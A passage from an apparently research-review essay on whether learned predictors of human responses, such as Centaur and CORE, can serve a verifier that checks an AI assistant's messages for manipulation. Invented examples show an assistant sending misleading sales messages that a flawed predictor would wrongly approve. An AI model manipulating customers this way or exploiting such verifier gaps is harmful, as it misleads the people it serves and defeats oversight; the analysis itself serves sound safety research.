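| Horizon task | Reward learning | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Search among 30 related options | GP-UCB (Bayesian) | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.76 |
| Structured bandit | GP-UCB (Bayesian) | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| Stating the probability of a shock | None | 4.07 | 5.11 | – |
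| Stating probabilities about weather | None | 2.37 | 2.64 | – |

The Bayesian model predicted choices clearly worse than both Llama and Centaur in the two tasks it was tested on. With 30 options, random guessing scores 3.40, so the Bayesian model did only a little better than chance. In both tasks, participants learn which option gives the highest reward, and no one else tries to change their minds.

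The last two rows are closer to the function h, because people in those tasks report probabilities. In the first of these tasks, participants repeatedly stated how likely each of two pictures was to precede an electric shock. One participant began at 50% for both, moved to 59.33% for one picture after a shock, and stayed there through several trials without a shock. A Bayesian observer would have lowered the estimate, since the absence of a shock is also evidence. In the weather task, one participant put the probability of normal weather on a random day in England at 50% and the probability of weather that is not normal at 20%, whereas an ideal Bayesian observer's two estimates would add up to 100%.

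The main appeal of learned predictors is that a network can learn such habits from data. But Binz and colleagues didn't fit a competing model to either task, so their study doesn't show whether a Bayesian model with realistic limits would have done better or worse. Such a model was available for the weather task, where the study that supplied the data attributes this kind of incoherence to a form of Bayesian inference.

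Centaur's scores on these two tasks are also hard to convert into the error a verifier needs. A score of 4.07 nats means Centaur assigned a typical probability of 0.017 to the exact number a person gave. The score does not depend on whether the rest of the probability was on nearby or distant numbers, so a predictor that is usually wrong by half a percentage point can have the same score as one that is usually wrong by 30 points.

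### Human data count for more than size

Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments comes much more from the human data than from the size of the network. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. In the eight models they compared most closely, fine-tuning improved the score by 0.188 nats on average. Increasing the size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters within one model family improved it by only 0.019. With adapters of rank 32, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many. Size still made a clear difference on experiments outside the training data.

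More participants of the same kind would probably not help much. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the training data, the gain for their largest model shrank, from 0.016 nats to 0.013, 0.009 and finally 0.008. They conclude that the range of experiments in the training data is what limits these models. Researchers disagree about whether the models use the content of the experiments at all or rely mostly on patterns in the sequence of choices.

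Other groups have trained similar models on different records:

- Socrates: *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) describes a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in 210 social science experiments.
- Be.FM: its training data combine experiments, surveys and the behavioural science literature.
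- HumanLLM: Oh and Gobet describe its training data as social media text. Lei and Wang (2026), in *HumanLLM*, aim to predict what a particular individual will do, think and write.
- Chiron: Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, used questionnaires, personal writing, online posts and social science experiments.

Chiron's training data come closest to meeting an effect-based specification because they include treatment effects. Ye and colleagues rarely had access to individual responses from the experiments, so they generated virtual respondents whose answers matched the published averages, spreads and treatment effects, and trained the model on those. In principle, this method can use thousands of studies whose raw data are private. But many different populations share the same average and spread, so the published figures don't determine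 how any one person would respond.

### Predicting the next response and simulating a session

All of Centaur's scores above come from predicting one response at a time, given the participant's real responses up to that point. If the model predicts W and the participant presses H, the transcript for the next prediction contains H.

In an open-loop simulation, the model draws a response from its probabilities, the experiment's program returns the feedback for that response, and both go into the transcript before the next draw. If the model gives an early response that no person would give, it draws every later response from a transcript that contains it.

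A verifier needs open-loop simulation for any conversation longer than one message, because the assistant's second message depends on the customer's reply to the first, and the conversation has not taken place yet, so there are no real replies to feed in. Small errors can add up over a simulated conversation. Suppose that, whatever came before, the predictor is off by at most 0.02 in the probability of any set of possible next replies. After 20 replies, the probability of an outcome such as "the customer buys the plan" could be off by as much as 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. Errors may partly cancel, but a good score on single responses does not rule out this worst case.

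Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately crude model that mostly repeats the last choice. For example, a person might play two slot machines for 100 rounds. The first machine pays more often until round 50, when the odds reverse without warning. The person notices after five rounds and switches for good. A model that repeats the previous choice with a probability of 0.99 correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first and scores 0.06 nats, which is excellent. When run open-loop, the same model has a 60% chance of never switching in the last 50 rounds, because it doesn't respond to rewards.

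The first of Binz and colleagues' three open-loop tests used the horizon task. In each game, participants follow instructions for four rounds and then choose freely between two slot machines for either one or six more. Centaur averaged 54.12 points in simulated runs and people averaged 52.78, scores that were statistically equivalent within a margin of 3 points. Centaur was also about as likely as people to choose the less familiar machine to gain information.

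The second test was the two-step task. Participants pick one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and then look for treasure there. Suppose a ship lands on its less usual planet and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the same ship again, while one who thinks about the routes will take the other ship, because it usually flies to that planet. Some people play one way, some the other, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated players showed the same variety, which matters for a specification that has to describe more than the average person.

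In the third test, Centaur predicted how players behave in four economic games. Some of the players were people, and the others were an artificial agent with matching statistics. Centaur was right 64% of the time about the people and 35% about the agent. Human participants had shown the same pattern in the original study. This is evidence that Centaur's predictions are specific to people, but it is little evidence about whether a long simulation stays realistic.

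Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the reversal game described above. Centaur predicted single choices better than the assistant version of Llama did, but Llama produced a more realistic reversal when the models ran open-loop. Centaur reacted only weakly to the reversal. In some runs it never switched machines, and in others it wavered between the two, seemingly at random.

The comparison in this game was not with people, however. Namazova and colleagues generated the reference data with a standard learning model, which updates the value V of the chosen machine after each reward r:

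V ← V + 0.5(r − V)

If the first machine has a value of 0.8 and the second 0.2, this simulated learner picks the first with a probability of 0.82. One round without a reward lowers the first machine's value to 0.4 and the probability of picking it to 0.62, and a second lowers the probability to 0.50. People may well react more slowly, but earlier experiments have found that they do reverse their preference, so a simulated person who never does is wrong.

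For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues used data from 31 participants. People explore more when they have six free choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted single choices about as well as the hand-built model, but its simulated behaviour did not show this effect. Its choices also did not improve over the course of a game the way people's did.

The two groups thus reached different conclusions about the same task, though both could be right about what they measured. A simulator that explores as much in short games as in long ones can match people's average earnings and average exploration, yet miss the effect the experiment was designed to detect. An effect-based specification is about the difference between two conditions, with and without the message, so Namazova and colleagues' result is more relevant.

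In a third task, which was not in Centaur's training data, people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes occasionally. A hand-built model with four parameters did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation. Centaur kept to the old rule too often after a change and abandoned correct rules too often.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes the data that models like Centaur generate as "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior", but also asks for continual calibration against held-out human data. For a verifier, this calibration would have to use the quantity in the specification. For example, if the specification limits how far a conversation may shift a belief, the test is whether simulated and real people have the same distribution of beliefs, both after the conversation and without it.

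Simulation is also slow. According to the preprint, one run of a typical two-step experiment takes about 30 minutes, while the average participant needs about 20. At that rate, one machine running 10,000 simulated sessions one after another would take about seven months. Smaller models would be considerably faster.

### Why an assistant is a poor stand-in for a person

The easiest way to simulate a customer is to ask an existing AI assistant to play one, which requires no human data or training. However, the assistant's developers have optimized it for something other than resembling people.

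For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to contribute experiments to Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. Psych-201 contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. It adds studies of children and of people in different countries, and covers new topics such as language, moral judgment and the detection of phishing emails.

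They then compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models after post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, which all have public weights. Post-training made the models worse at predicting people in almost every case. The effect was measured with d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores. On average, d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

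These effects are small by the usual standards of psychology, but so was the advantage over Llama that Centaur gained from training on ten million human choices. On Psych-101, that advantage was d = 0.20, which corresponded to 0.14 nats. If the spread were the same in Psych-201, a d of 0.11 would be about 0.08 nats, more than half of Centaur's gain. The conversion is rough because the two datasets contain different tasks.

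The penalty grew with each generation of instruction-following Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the base models became better at predicting people. A developer who switches to the latest assistant to simulate customers therefore can't assume that the simulation has improved. The comparison did not include the leading commercial assistants, so the size of their penalty is unknown.

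Overconfidence may partly explain why assistants predict human responses less well than base models do, but post-training also changes which answer the model gives the highest probability. Human responses vary, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer is penalized heavily when people give another. If this were the only problem, the assistant's most probable answer would still match people's choices as often as the base model's does. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often on tasks with a fixed set of options.

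The penalty was largest in language and reasoning tasks. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would be a serious flaw in a simulated customer, because manipulation often works through errors in reasoning, and a model that has lost those errors can't reproduce their effect. As an invented example, suppose an assistant writes "nine out of ten people who cancelled this plan regretted it", based on ten hand-picked customers. Real customers might go from 0.30 to 0.55, while a stand-in trained to reason well might discount the claim and go only to 0.35. With ε at 0.20, the message would pass a check that uses the stand-in, even though the shift of 0.25 in real customers breaks the rule.

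The bias can also run in the other direction. Ye and colleagues note that simulated respondents tend to cluster around typical answers, which inflates treatment effects when researchers measure them in standard deviations. If a message moves people by 5 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 25, the effect is 0.2. If simulated people also move by 5 points but their answers have a standard deviation of only 5, the effect is 1.0. A limit on the shift itself, like the inequality with ε, avoids this distortion. But since assistants may exaggerate some effects and miss others, no fixed correction factor would make them safe to use.

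Whether further training makes a language model more or less like people depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, a language model with additional training on human responses, predicted people better than its base model did, including on new tasks in Psych-201. Three other Llama variants, trained for purposes such as following instructions or reasoning, did no better than the base model when Binz and colleagues tested them on Psych-101. A verifier who wants a simulated person should therefore start from a base model, or from one trained on human responses, and check its open-loop behaviour against real people before relying on it.

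## Opacity: what the predictors compute and whether it can be read

The argument for replacing Bayesian observers also requires that researchers know enough about how learned predictors reach their answers. Critics who call predictors such as Centaur opaque have three separate complaints:

- Nobody may know which part of the input drives the answer. A predictor could get an insurance customer right by using the assistant's message, or by extending a pattern in the customer's earlier answers.
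- The predictor has no stated mechanism. Unlike a Bayesian observer model, Centaur comes with no claim about what goes on in a person's head.
- Nobody can read the computation inside the network. Anyone can inspect the weights, but a list of 70 billion numbers explains very little.

Of these problems, opacity hinders verification the least. The weights define the function f completely, so a proof can work through the arithmetic without anyone understanding it, provided the network is small enough for the proof tools.

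Doubt about the input matters most, because a predictor that ignores the content of messages will lead a verifier to approve messages it should reject. Suppose f responds only to a message's format and outputs 0.33 for the insurance customer whatever the assistant writes. The predicted effect is then always 0.03, far below an ε of 0.20. The verifier could prove that every message meets the specification, including one that moves real customers from 0.30 to 0.80.

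### Removing the task from the transcript

Besides the instructions, stimuli and feedback, Centaur's transcripts contain the participant's earlier responses, which can be very informative on their own.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) separates the choice history from the information about the task. Centaur still predicted people better than hand-built models when the transcript contained no information about the task. In other tasks, it fell short of those models once Xie and Zhu removed the choice history. They suspect that Centaur has learned a shortcut that does not depend on the task.

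Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They tested three changes: deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the key presses, and replacing the instructions with an instruction to output J whenever the brackets that open a response appear. A model that followed this last instruction would have predicted J every time and scored very badly, but Centaur didn't follow it. With the instructions missing or misleading, Centaur predicted people better than the hand-built models in all four tasks, and with only the key presses left, it still did so in two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

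The tests don't fully support that conclusion. Even without instructions, the rest of the transcript reveals a lot about the task. In one game, each line describes a tree, whether the participant planted it, and the points that planting would have earned, so a person could work out the game from the transcript too. The transcripts also show participants pressing keys other than J, so a good predictor of those participants should disregard the order to output J.

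The hand-built models were also weak baselines. In one of the four tasks, the baseline was GP-UCB, which was only a little better than random guessing among 30 options.

If a predictor stays accurate after some text is removed, the remaining text is enough for a good prediction, but the predictor may still use the removed text when it is present. In all four tasks, Centaur did significantly better with the original transcript than with any altered version. Liu and Ding interpret this as sensitivity to context, though they add that the original transcripts may have resembled Centaur's training data more closely.

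### Masking the content

Oh and Gobet answered with a more detailed test of eight of their own models on 27 experiments. They removed information from the transcripts in steps and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained:

R = (ln k − NLL_ablated) / (ln k − NLL_original)

Here k is the number of response options, and ln k is the score of a model that gives them all the same probability. R, the information retained, is 1 if the removal does not change the score, 0 if the model does only as well as guessing, and negative if it does worse.

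The table's last column shows each average converted to nats for an illustrative two-option task, where guessing scores 0.69 and the model scores 0.44 with the full transcript.

| Version of the transcript | What remains | R | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| No instructions | Stimuli, feedback, choices | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Content masked | Layout of each trial, choices, list of allowed responses | −0.12 | 0.72 |
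| History only | Choices, list of allowed responses | −0.26 | 0.76 |

The most informative version is the masked one, which keeps the layout of every trial but replaces the details with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape". Masking accounts for 75.7% of the total loss, compared with 12.5% for removing the instructions and 11.7% for removing the layout, so the models learned more than the repeating pattern of the transcripts.

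Both sides therefore agree that missing instructions reduce accuracy only slightly. Oh and Gobet also confirm that choice history alone preserves accuracy in the two sequential tasks where Xie and Zhu found this, but it does not do so on average across the 27 experiments.

A model that lacks information can get an R of 0 by giving every option the same probability. Negative values mean the model is making confident mistakes, perhaps because its training data included no transcripts full of "some points". Part of the 75.7% may therefore reflect unfamiliar input rather than missing content. A cleaner test would train a second model on masked transcripts from the start and measure how well it predicts choices from history and layout.

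The average is also sensitive to tasks where a model barely beats guessing. If the original score is 0.68 and masking raises it to 0.72, R is about −2, although the score changed by only 0.04 nats. The ranking of the four versions is more robust, because Oh and Gobet tested it with methods that use only ranks, and it held for all eight models.

Masking also removes the stimulus for the choice being predicted, and nobody could predict a choice between two gambles without knowing what they are. The large loss is good evidence that the models use the current question. But because Oh and Gobet masked stimuli and feedback together, it does not show how well the models use what a person learned earlier. Oh and Gobet also tested their own smaller models, whereas the critics had tested Centaur itself.

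Oh and Gobet's other test shuffled the earlier trials into 50 random orders for each prediction. In one experiment, 768 participants saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The trios were independent, so their order carried no information. In the other, 1,295 participants chose between smaller sooner and larger later payments, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions for the odd-one-out task but did change those for the payment choices, as it should.

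This result is weaker evidence than the masking result. In the odd-one-out task, a model that ignored earlier trials would also be unaffected by their order. With the payments, shuffling produces sequences that the experiment could never have generated, so the predictions might change only because the transcript looks unusual.

Together, the tests make it likely that these predictors use a message's content. A verifier also needs to know whether the prediction changes by the right amount when a message changes. To test this, one could write two versions of the insurance message that differ in a single fact, such as a saving of £200 or £2 a year, show each to a different group of people, and compare the difference in their beliefs with the difference in f. R cannot replace this comparison because it measures lost accuracy, not the size of an effect.

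### Objections to a model without a mechanism

Many cognitive scientists would be dissatisfied even with a predictor that used every message correctly. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur has not been put through severe tests and lacks basic human cognitive limits, so simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. They add that even if it behaved like people under such changes, this would bring no clear theoretical insight.

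Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of cognition has to rule out some behaviour. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or better memory for long lists than for short ones. Centaur's training method could reproduce either pattern if the data contained it. Orr and colleagues therefore see Centaur as a step towards a "unified model of behavior" rather than a model of cognition.

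They also point out that the model has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. This ratio overstates the model's freedom to fit those choices, because training changed only the small added matrices, which have about ten parameters per choice. That is still far more than any hand-built theory has.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ascription fallacy", in which people treat matching outputs as evidence of matching processes. The researchers gave other language models a description of the two-step task (the game with spaceships and planets) without training them on it. These models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If several different systems fit equally well, we cannot tell from the fit which of them works like a person. *From Prediction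 to Understanding* (2025), a review of such models in brain science, also finds only limited evidence that they capture real mechanisms. Oh and Gobet acknowledge the same limitation in their own models.

A verifier could reply that a proof holds as long as f is within δ of h for every context and message, whether f works like a mind or like a lookup table.

The reply fully answers some objections, including one from *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that Centaur only ever performs one task, which is to continue a story about someone in an experiment. By the paper's standard, all 12,720 pairs of experiments in Psych-101 are pairs of identical tasks, so Centaur is not a general model of cognition. This does not count against using such a model as f, because a verifier wants f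 to do exactly this kind of task, continuing a story about a customer who has just read a message.

The reply is weak because it requires f to be within δ of h everywhere, and researchers can compare f with people only on a sample of messages. Many different functions agree on any sample. Suppose the longer messages in the tests also contained stronger evidence. Predictor A responds to the evidence and predictor B to the length, and both score very well on held-out data. An assistant then writes a short message, "Your doctor accepts only this plan," and real customers' judgments move from 0.30 to 0.75. A also outputs 0.75, but B outputs 0.33, as it does for other short messages. A verifier who relies on B therefore approves a message with an effect of 0.45. More tests with messages from the same source would not have revealed the difference, because length and evidence go together in all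 of them.

A mechanism helps because it limits how people can respond. If people reacted only to a message's likelihood ratio, as Augenblick and colleagues assume when they fit their curve, all messages with the same ratio would have the same effect on a given person. Researchers could then test a few dozen ratios instead of every possible wording. They would still have to determine each new message's ratio, which is hard for ordinary language.

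The mechanism also has to be true. The Bayesian model that predicted people would see 66 and 78 as multiples of 6 had a clearly stated mechanism, but most people saw only even numbers. So the verifier's reply holds where tests have covered the kinds of messages the assistant will send. For other messages, a good score is not enough, and a verifier needs evidence for a mechanism.

### Using a network to improve a readable theory

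An unreadable network can help researchers write a theory that they can read. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, start from the usual way of improving a theory, which is to study its largest errors. If people's true response is h, a theory predicts g, and the recorded data y contain noise with variance σ², then on average

E[(y − g)²] = E[(h − g)²] + σ²

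In a very large dataset, a theory's biggest errors come mostly from noise in the data. Scientific regret minimization therefore looks for cases where the theory's predictions disagree with those of a neural network trained on the same data. This works better than studying the theory's raw errors once the network's own errors are small compared with the noise.

They applied the method to 15.2 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot avoid everyone. The initial theory added up a value for each character and subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Its largest raw error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. Only 11% to 26% did so in 44 similar dilemmas, so the 99.4% figure was almost certainly noise.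 The theory's largest disagreements with the network pointed to a real pattern, which is that people save humans over animals even when the humans are crossing illegally.

Agrawal and colleagues added this principle and others like it over four rounds, which raised the theory's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. Anyone can read the resulting list of features and weights. New experiments confirmed some of the discoveries, including that people are less willing to save a criminal than another human when the alternative is saving a dog.

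However, the theory had only 1.2 percentage points to make up. On the game 4-in-a-row, where the gap was 0.30 nats, a revision guided by a network closed only 0.03 nats of it. The method can also carry the network's mistakes into the theory. If the network relies on message length, a researcher who follows the disagreements will add length to the theory unless they recognize that this makes no psychological sense.

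### Networks small enough to draw

Researchers can also train a network small enough to examine completely. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted such networks to the choices of animals and people learning from rewards. After each choice, a recurrent network updates one internal number per unit and carries only those numbers forward. For the animals, one to four units were enough to match larger networks.

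With a single unit and two options, the network's state is its current preference, which one can write as the log odds of choosing option A:

L = ln(P(A) / P(B))

A trial has four possible outcomes, since the animal chooses A or B and is or is not rewarded. Li and colleagues plot the change in L against its current value for each outcome, and together the four curves describe the model completely.

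The plots allow a direct comparison with Bayesian observers. In one task, two monkeys chose between two options, A and B. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities sometimes swapped without warning. Suppose an observer thinks A has a 0.50 probability of being the better option. If A is chosen and gives no reward, Bayes' rule lowers this to 0.30, leaving aside the chance of a swap. If B is chosen and gives a reward, the result is also 0.30, because the two events are equally strong evidence for B. In the network fitted to one monkey's choices, the two events had different effects. Unrewarded choices moved the preference towards indifference, whichever option the monkey had chosen.

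Across the animal datasets, the small networks predicted choices better than all the hand-built models, including ideal Bayesian observers with full knowledge of the task. This adds to the limited evidence that learned predictors can outperform Bayesian observers, but the result covers only animals learning from rewards.

In three human tasks, networks with 5 to 20 units did best. People usually contribute only 150 to 200 trials each, but a small network needs 500 to 3,000 trials to outperform hand-built models. Li and colleagues therefore trained a large network on all participants, then trained a small one to reproduce the large network's probabilities for one individual. For one mouse, this reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

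The researchers acknowledge that the plots become hard to interpret when a task has many possible inputs. A trial with two options and two outcomes needs four curves, but a chat with an insurance assistant would need a curve for every message the assistant might write.

### Theories written as code

Language models can also write theories for people to read. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called GeCCo. A language model receives a description of a task, some participants' responses and a code template, and writes three candidate theories as short Python functions. Software fits these functions to other participants' responses and sends the best one back to the model with a request to improve on it. After ten rounds, the researchers compare the best function with the best published theory on a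 third group of participants.

One of the four tasks asks people to choose between two options with four yes-or-no features, each with a validity that indicates how reliable it is. The winning program gives each option the value

value = Σ featureᵢ × validityᵢ × dⁱ

where i runs from 0 to 3. If d is close to 0, only the first feature counts. If d is 1, all four count according to their validity. A single number thus covers several strategies that psychologists had treated as separate theories.

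Rmus and colleagues compared models using a score that penalizes every free parameter, where lower is better. The program averaged 39.4, and the best published theory averaged 52.0. They note that d acts like the strength of the prior in a Bayesian account of these strategies, although the program does no Bayesian updating.

Across the four tasks, the programs captured as much of the explainable variation in behaviour as Centaur did. At least for narrow laboratory tasks, this is evidence that a model can be both readable and accurate, which Dalrymple and colleagues doubt.

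Automatically written theories need checking. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, ran GeCCo five times on each of three tasks, and only three of the five final models for each task were valid. Some of the invalid models used the response they were supposed to predict, and some computed the score incorrectly, for example with probabilities that did not add up to one.

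Kwon and colleagues' own method, DisCo, rejects such programs automatically. One check alters the data from later trials and rejects the program if an earlier prediction changes. Another forbids a type of code that could let the first prediction depend on the last observation. When they switched off these checks and a component that removes redundant parameters, the average score in one setting improved from 221 to 158, even though 17.8% of the accepted programs gave different answers to identical inputs.

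*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that combines readable code with analysis of a large network's internal activity. The method identifies situations in the two-step task where a language model predicts people's choices better than a hand-built theory, and summarizes which parts of the network are active in those situations. An AI agent then proposes a mechanism that could explain the difference, and the proposal becomes code that researchers can fit to those choices.

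### CORE: readable principles, unreadable details

The readable models above all take inputs that researchers have already turned into a few numbers, such as rewards or counts of pedestrians, but an assistant's message is ordinary text. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) tried to build a model, CORE (COntextual Retrieval and Encoding), that takes text as input and follows stated psychological principles.

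CORE converts a transcript into speech sounds and represents each as a list of numbers, xₜ. It stores associations in a memory matrix H, which it updates after every sound:

vₜ = xₜ − Hₜ₋₁ diag(αₜ) kₜ

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ diag(αₜ) + diag(βₜ) vₜ kₜᵀ

yₜ = Hₜ qₜ

The key kₜ works like an address in the memory. The first equation subtracts the memory's prediction at that address from the actual input, so vₜ is a prediction error. The second decays old content by the forgetting factors αₜ and adds the prediction error in proportion to the learning rates βₜ. The third retrieves the content stored under addresses similar to the query qₜ.

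For an example with single numbers, let the memory be 0.5, the forgetting factor 0.9, the key and input both 1, and the learning rate 0.4. The faded memory predicts 0.45, the error is 0.55, and the new memory is 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.67. Without forgetting, this is the rule the simulated learner used in the reversal game.

CORE stacks six layers of such memories and has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. Binz and Schulz trained CORE on 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201. On 597,873 choices from held-out sessions, its total negative log-likelihood was 262,572 (0.44 nats per choice), compared with 389,151 (0.65 nats per choice) for Centaur. CORE predicted better than Centaur in 47 of the 62 studies that the experiments came from.

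CORE had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on other sessions from the same experiments. Centaur had trained on the smaller Psych-101, and Binz and Schulz do not report retraining it on the newer data. Centaur's deficit is therefore probably due partly to unfamiliar experiments, since it had averaged 0.44 on held-out participants from the experiments in its own training set. However, some of the held-out sessions could have been in Centaur's training data, which would bias the comparison in its favour.

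A fairer comparison is with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Binz and Schulz trained one on the same sessions, with the same number of layers as CORE. It scored 0.55, and CORE did better in every study. Using speech sounds instead of ordinary text tokens explains only about 0.01 of this difference. The memory equations therefore seem to help, although Binz and Schulz trained CORE with only one random seed.

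When run open-loop, CORE also reproduced 50 of 67 effects (75%) from the original studies, including all 11 in exploration and 10 of 11 in reinforcement learning. It did worst in language and social judgment, with 7 of 12, probably because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments, which gave it little chance to learn about things like insurance plans.

Some of CORE's failures concern the effect of wording. It missed a framing effect in moral dilemmas, where people choose differently depending on how the same situation is described. It also failed to reproduce the finding that people plan more in a two-step task when the instructions are more intuitive. An effect-based specification limits treatment effects of text like these.

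Even the successes are little evidence that effect sizes are accurate, because an effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the right direction. If a message moves people by 0.20 and simulated people by 0.05, CORE could pass this test and still badly mislead a verifier.

Binz and Schulz found one resemblance to Bayesian observers inside CORE. A Bayesian who estimates a fixed average from noisy observations gives each successive observation less weight. With no prior knowledge, the second observation has a weight of one half and the tenth one tenth. CORE's learning rates also fell as a game went on. They fell in 15 of 17 experiments in the part of the fifth layer where the change was clearest, and on average in 89 of the layer's 128 dimensions. This is suggestive, but the other 39 dimensions did not show the decline, and learning rules without a prior can also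 have falling learning rates.

Binz and Schulz write that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not." The equations show that CORE stores prediction errors and forgets, but learned matrices determine what each key stands for, how strongly CORE stores a given sound and how fast it forgets that sound. To find out why one insurance message raised a prediction and another did not, a researcher would have to trace both through six layers of these matrices.

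## Predicting choices, predicting changes of belief, and judging the change

A learned predictor might predict the wrong quantity even if researchers could trace every step inside it. Most of these predictors are trained to predict a response, such as which gamble a person picks. A specification against manipulation instead limits a message's treatment effect, which is the change the message causes in a person's beliefs. People who write such specifications usually also care whether the change is legitimate, because someone who changes their mind for a good reason hasn't been manipulated.

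### Small errors and small effects

Suppose a message raises customers' average belief from 0.50 to 0.54, a treatment effect of 0.04. A predictor that is never off by more than 0.03 might output 0.53 without the message and 0.51 with it. Both predictions are good, but the predicted effect is −0.02, which has the wrong sign. With both errors reversed, the predictions are 0.47 and 0.57, and the predicted effect is 0.10. The error in the predicted effect can therefore reach 0.06, which is larger than the true effect.

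Write e₁ for the error with the message and e₀ for the error without it. The error in the predicted effect is e₁ − e₀, so the two cancel when they are alike. A predictor that overestimates everyone's interest in insurance by 0.10 still gets every effect right, provided it overestimates by 0.10 in both conditions. If the errors vary from case to case with a standard deviation of s in each condition and a correlation of ρ, the error in the effect has a standard deviation of

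s × √(2(1 − ρ))

If the predictions with and without the message each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the error in the predicted change has a standard deviation of 0.042 when the two errors are uncorrelated and 0.013 when they correlate at 0.9. Errors about the person tend to cancel because the same person appears in both conditions, but errors about the message remain because it appears in only one.

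Training on responses does little to correct errors about the message's effect. In the example, a predictor that outputs 0.52 in both conditions misses the whole effect. If customers answer yes or no, and half of them see the message, this predictor scores 0.0008 nats worse than a perfect one. Training on human choices improved Centaur's score by 0.14 nats, about 175 times that difference.

### Why chat logs can mislead

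How the training data were collected also matters. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are interested in a plan and give it a 0.50 probability of suiting them, while the other half give it 0.20. An assistant sends its sales message to 80% of the interested customers and 20% of the others, and the message has no effect on anyone. The average belief is then 0.44 among customers who received the message and 0.26 among those who did not. A network trained on these records, without a measure of interest, would predict both averages perfectly but estimate the message's effect as 0.18 instead of zero, and more records of the same kind would not correct the error.

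In a randomized experiment, a coin toss determines who gets the message. Both groups then contain the same mix of customers and average 0.35, so the comparison correctly shows no effect.

An AI assistant's logs are better than most observational records because the assistant often has no information about the customer beyond the conversation. If the log contains the whole conversation and the assistant picks its next message partly at random, researchers can fairly compare customers whose conversations were identical up to that point. But few conversations are identical, so the network has to extrapolate from similar ones.

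Experiments have a limit of their own, which is that nobody can both read a message and not read it. They reveal average effects for groups, never the effect on one person. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as an advantage of simulation, since a language model can answer as the same person twice:

τᵢ = g(1; xᵢ) − g(0; xᵢ)

Here g is the simulated response of a person with characteristics xᵢ, and 1 and 0 stand for treatment and no treatment. Both terms are predictions, so their errors may not cancel, and no experiment can check τᵢ for a single real person.

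### Forecasting survey experiments

Language models can forecast many experimental effects well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions.

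The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone does not explain it. Correlations were lower on a second set of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated effect sizes.

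A model's predictions can correlate highly with the measured effects and still be far from their actual sizes. If three messages have effects of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 and a model predicts 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20, the correlation is 1, but the largest error is 0.10. Halving every prediction would remove the errors in this example. With a correlation of 0.85, even the best linear correction leaves a typical error of about half the standard deviation of the effects, although part of that is sampling noise in the experiments. Overestimates are safe for a verifier who wants an upper limit, but a model that tends to overestimate can still underestimate the effect of a particular message.

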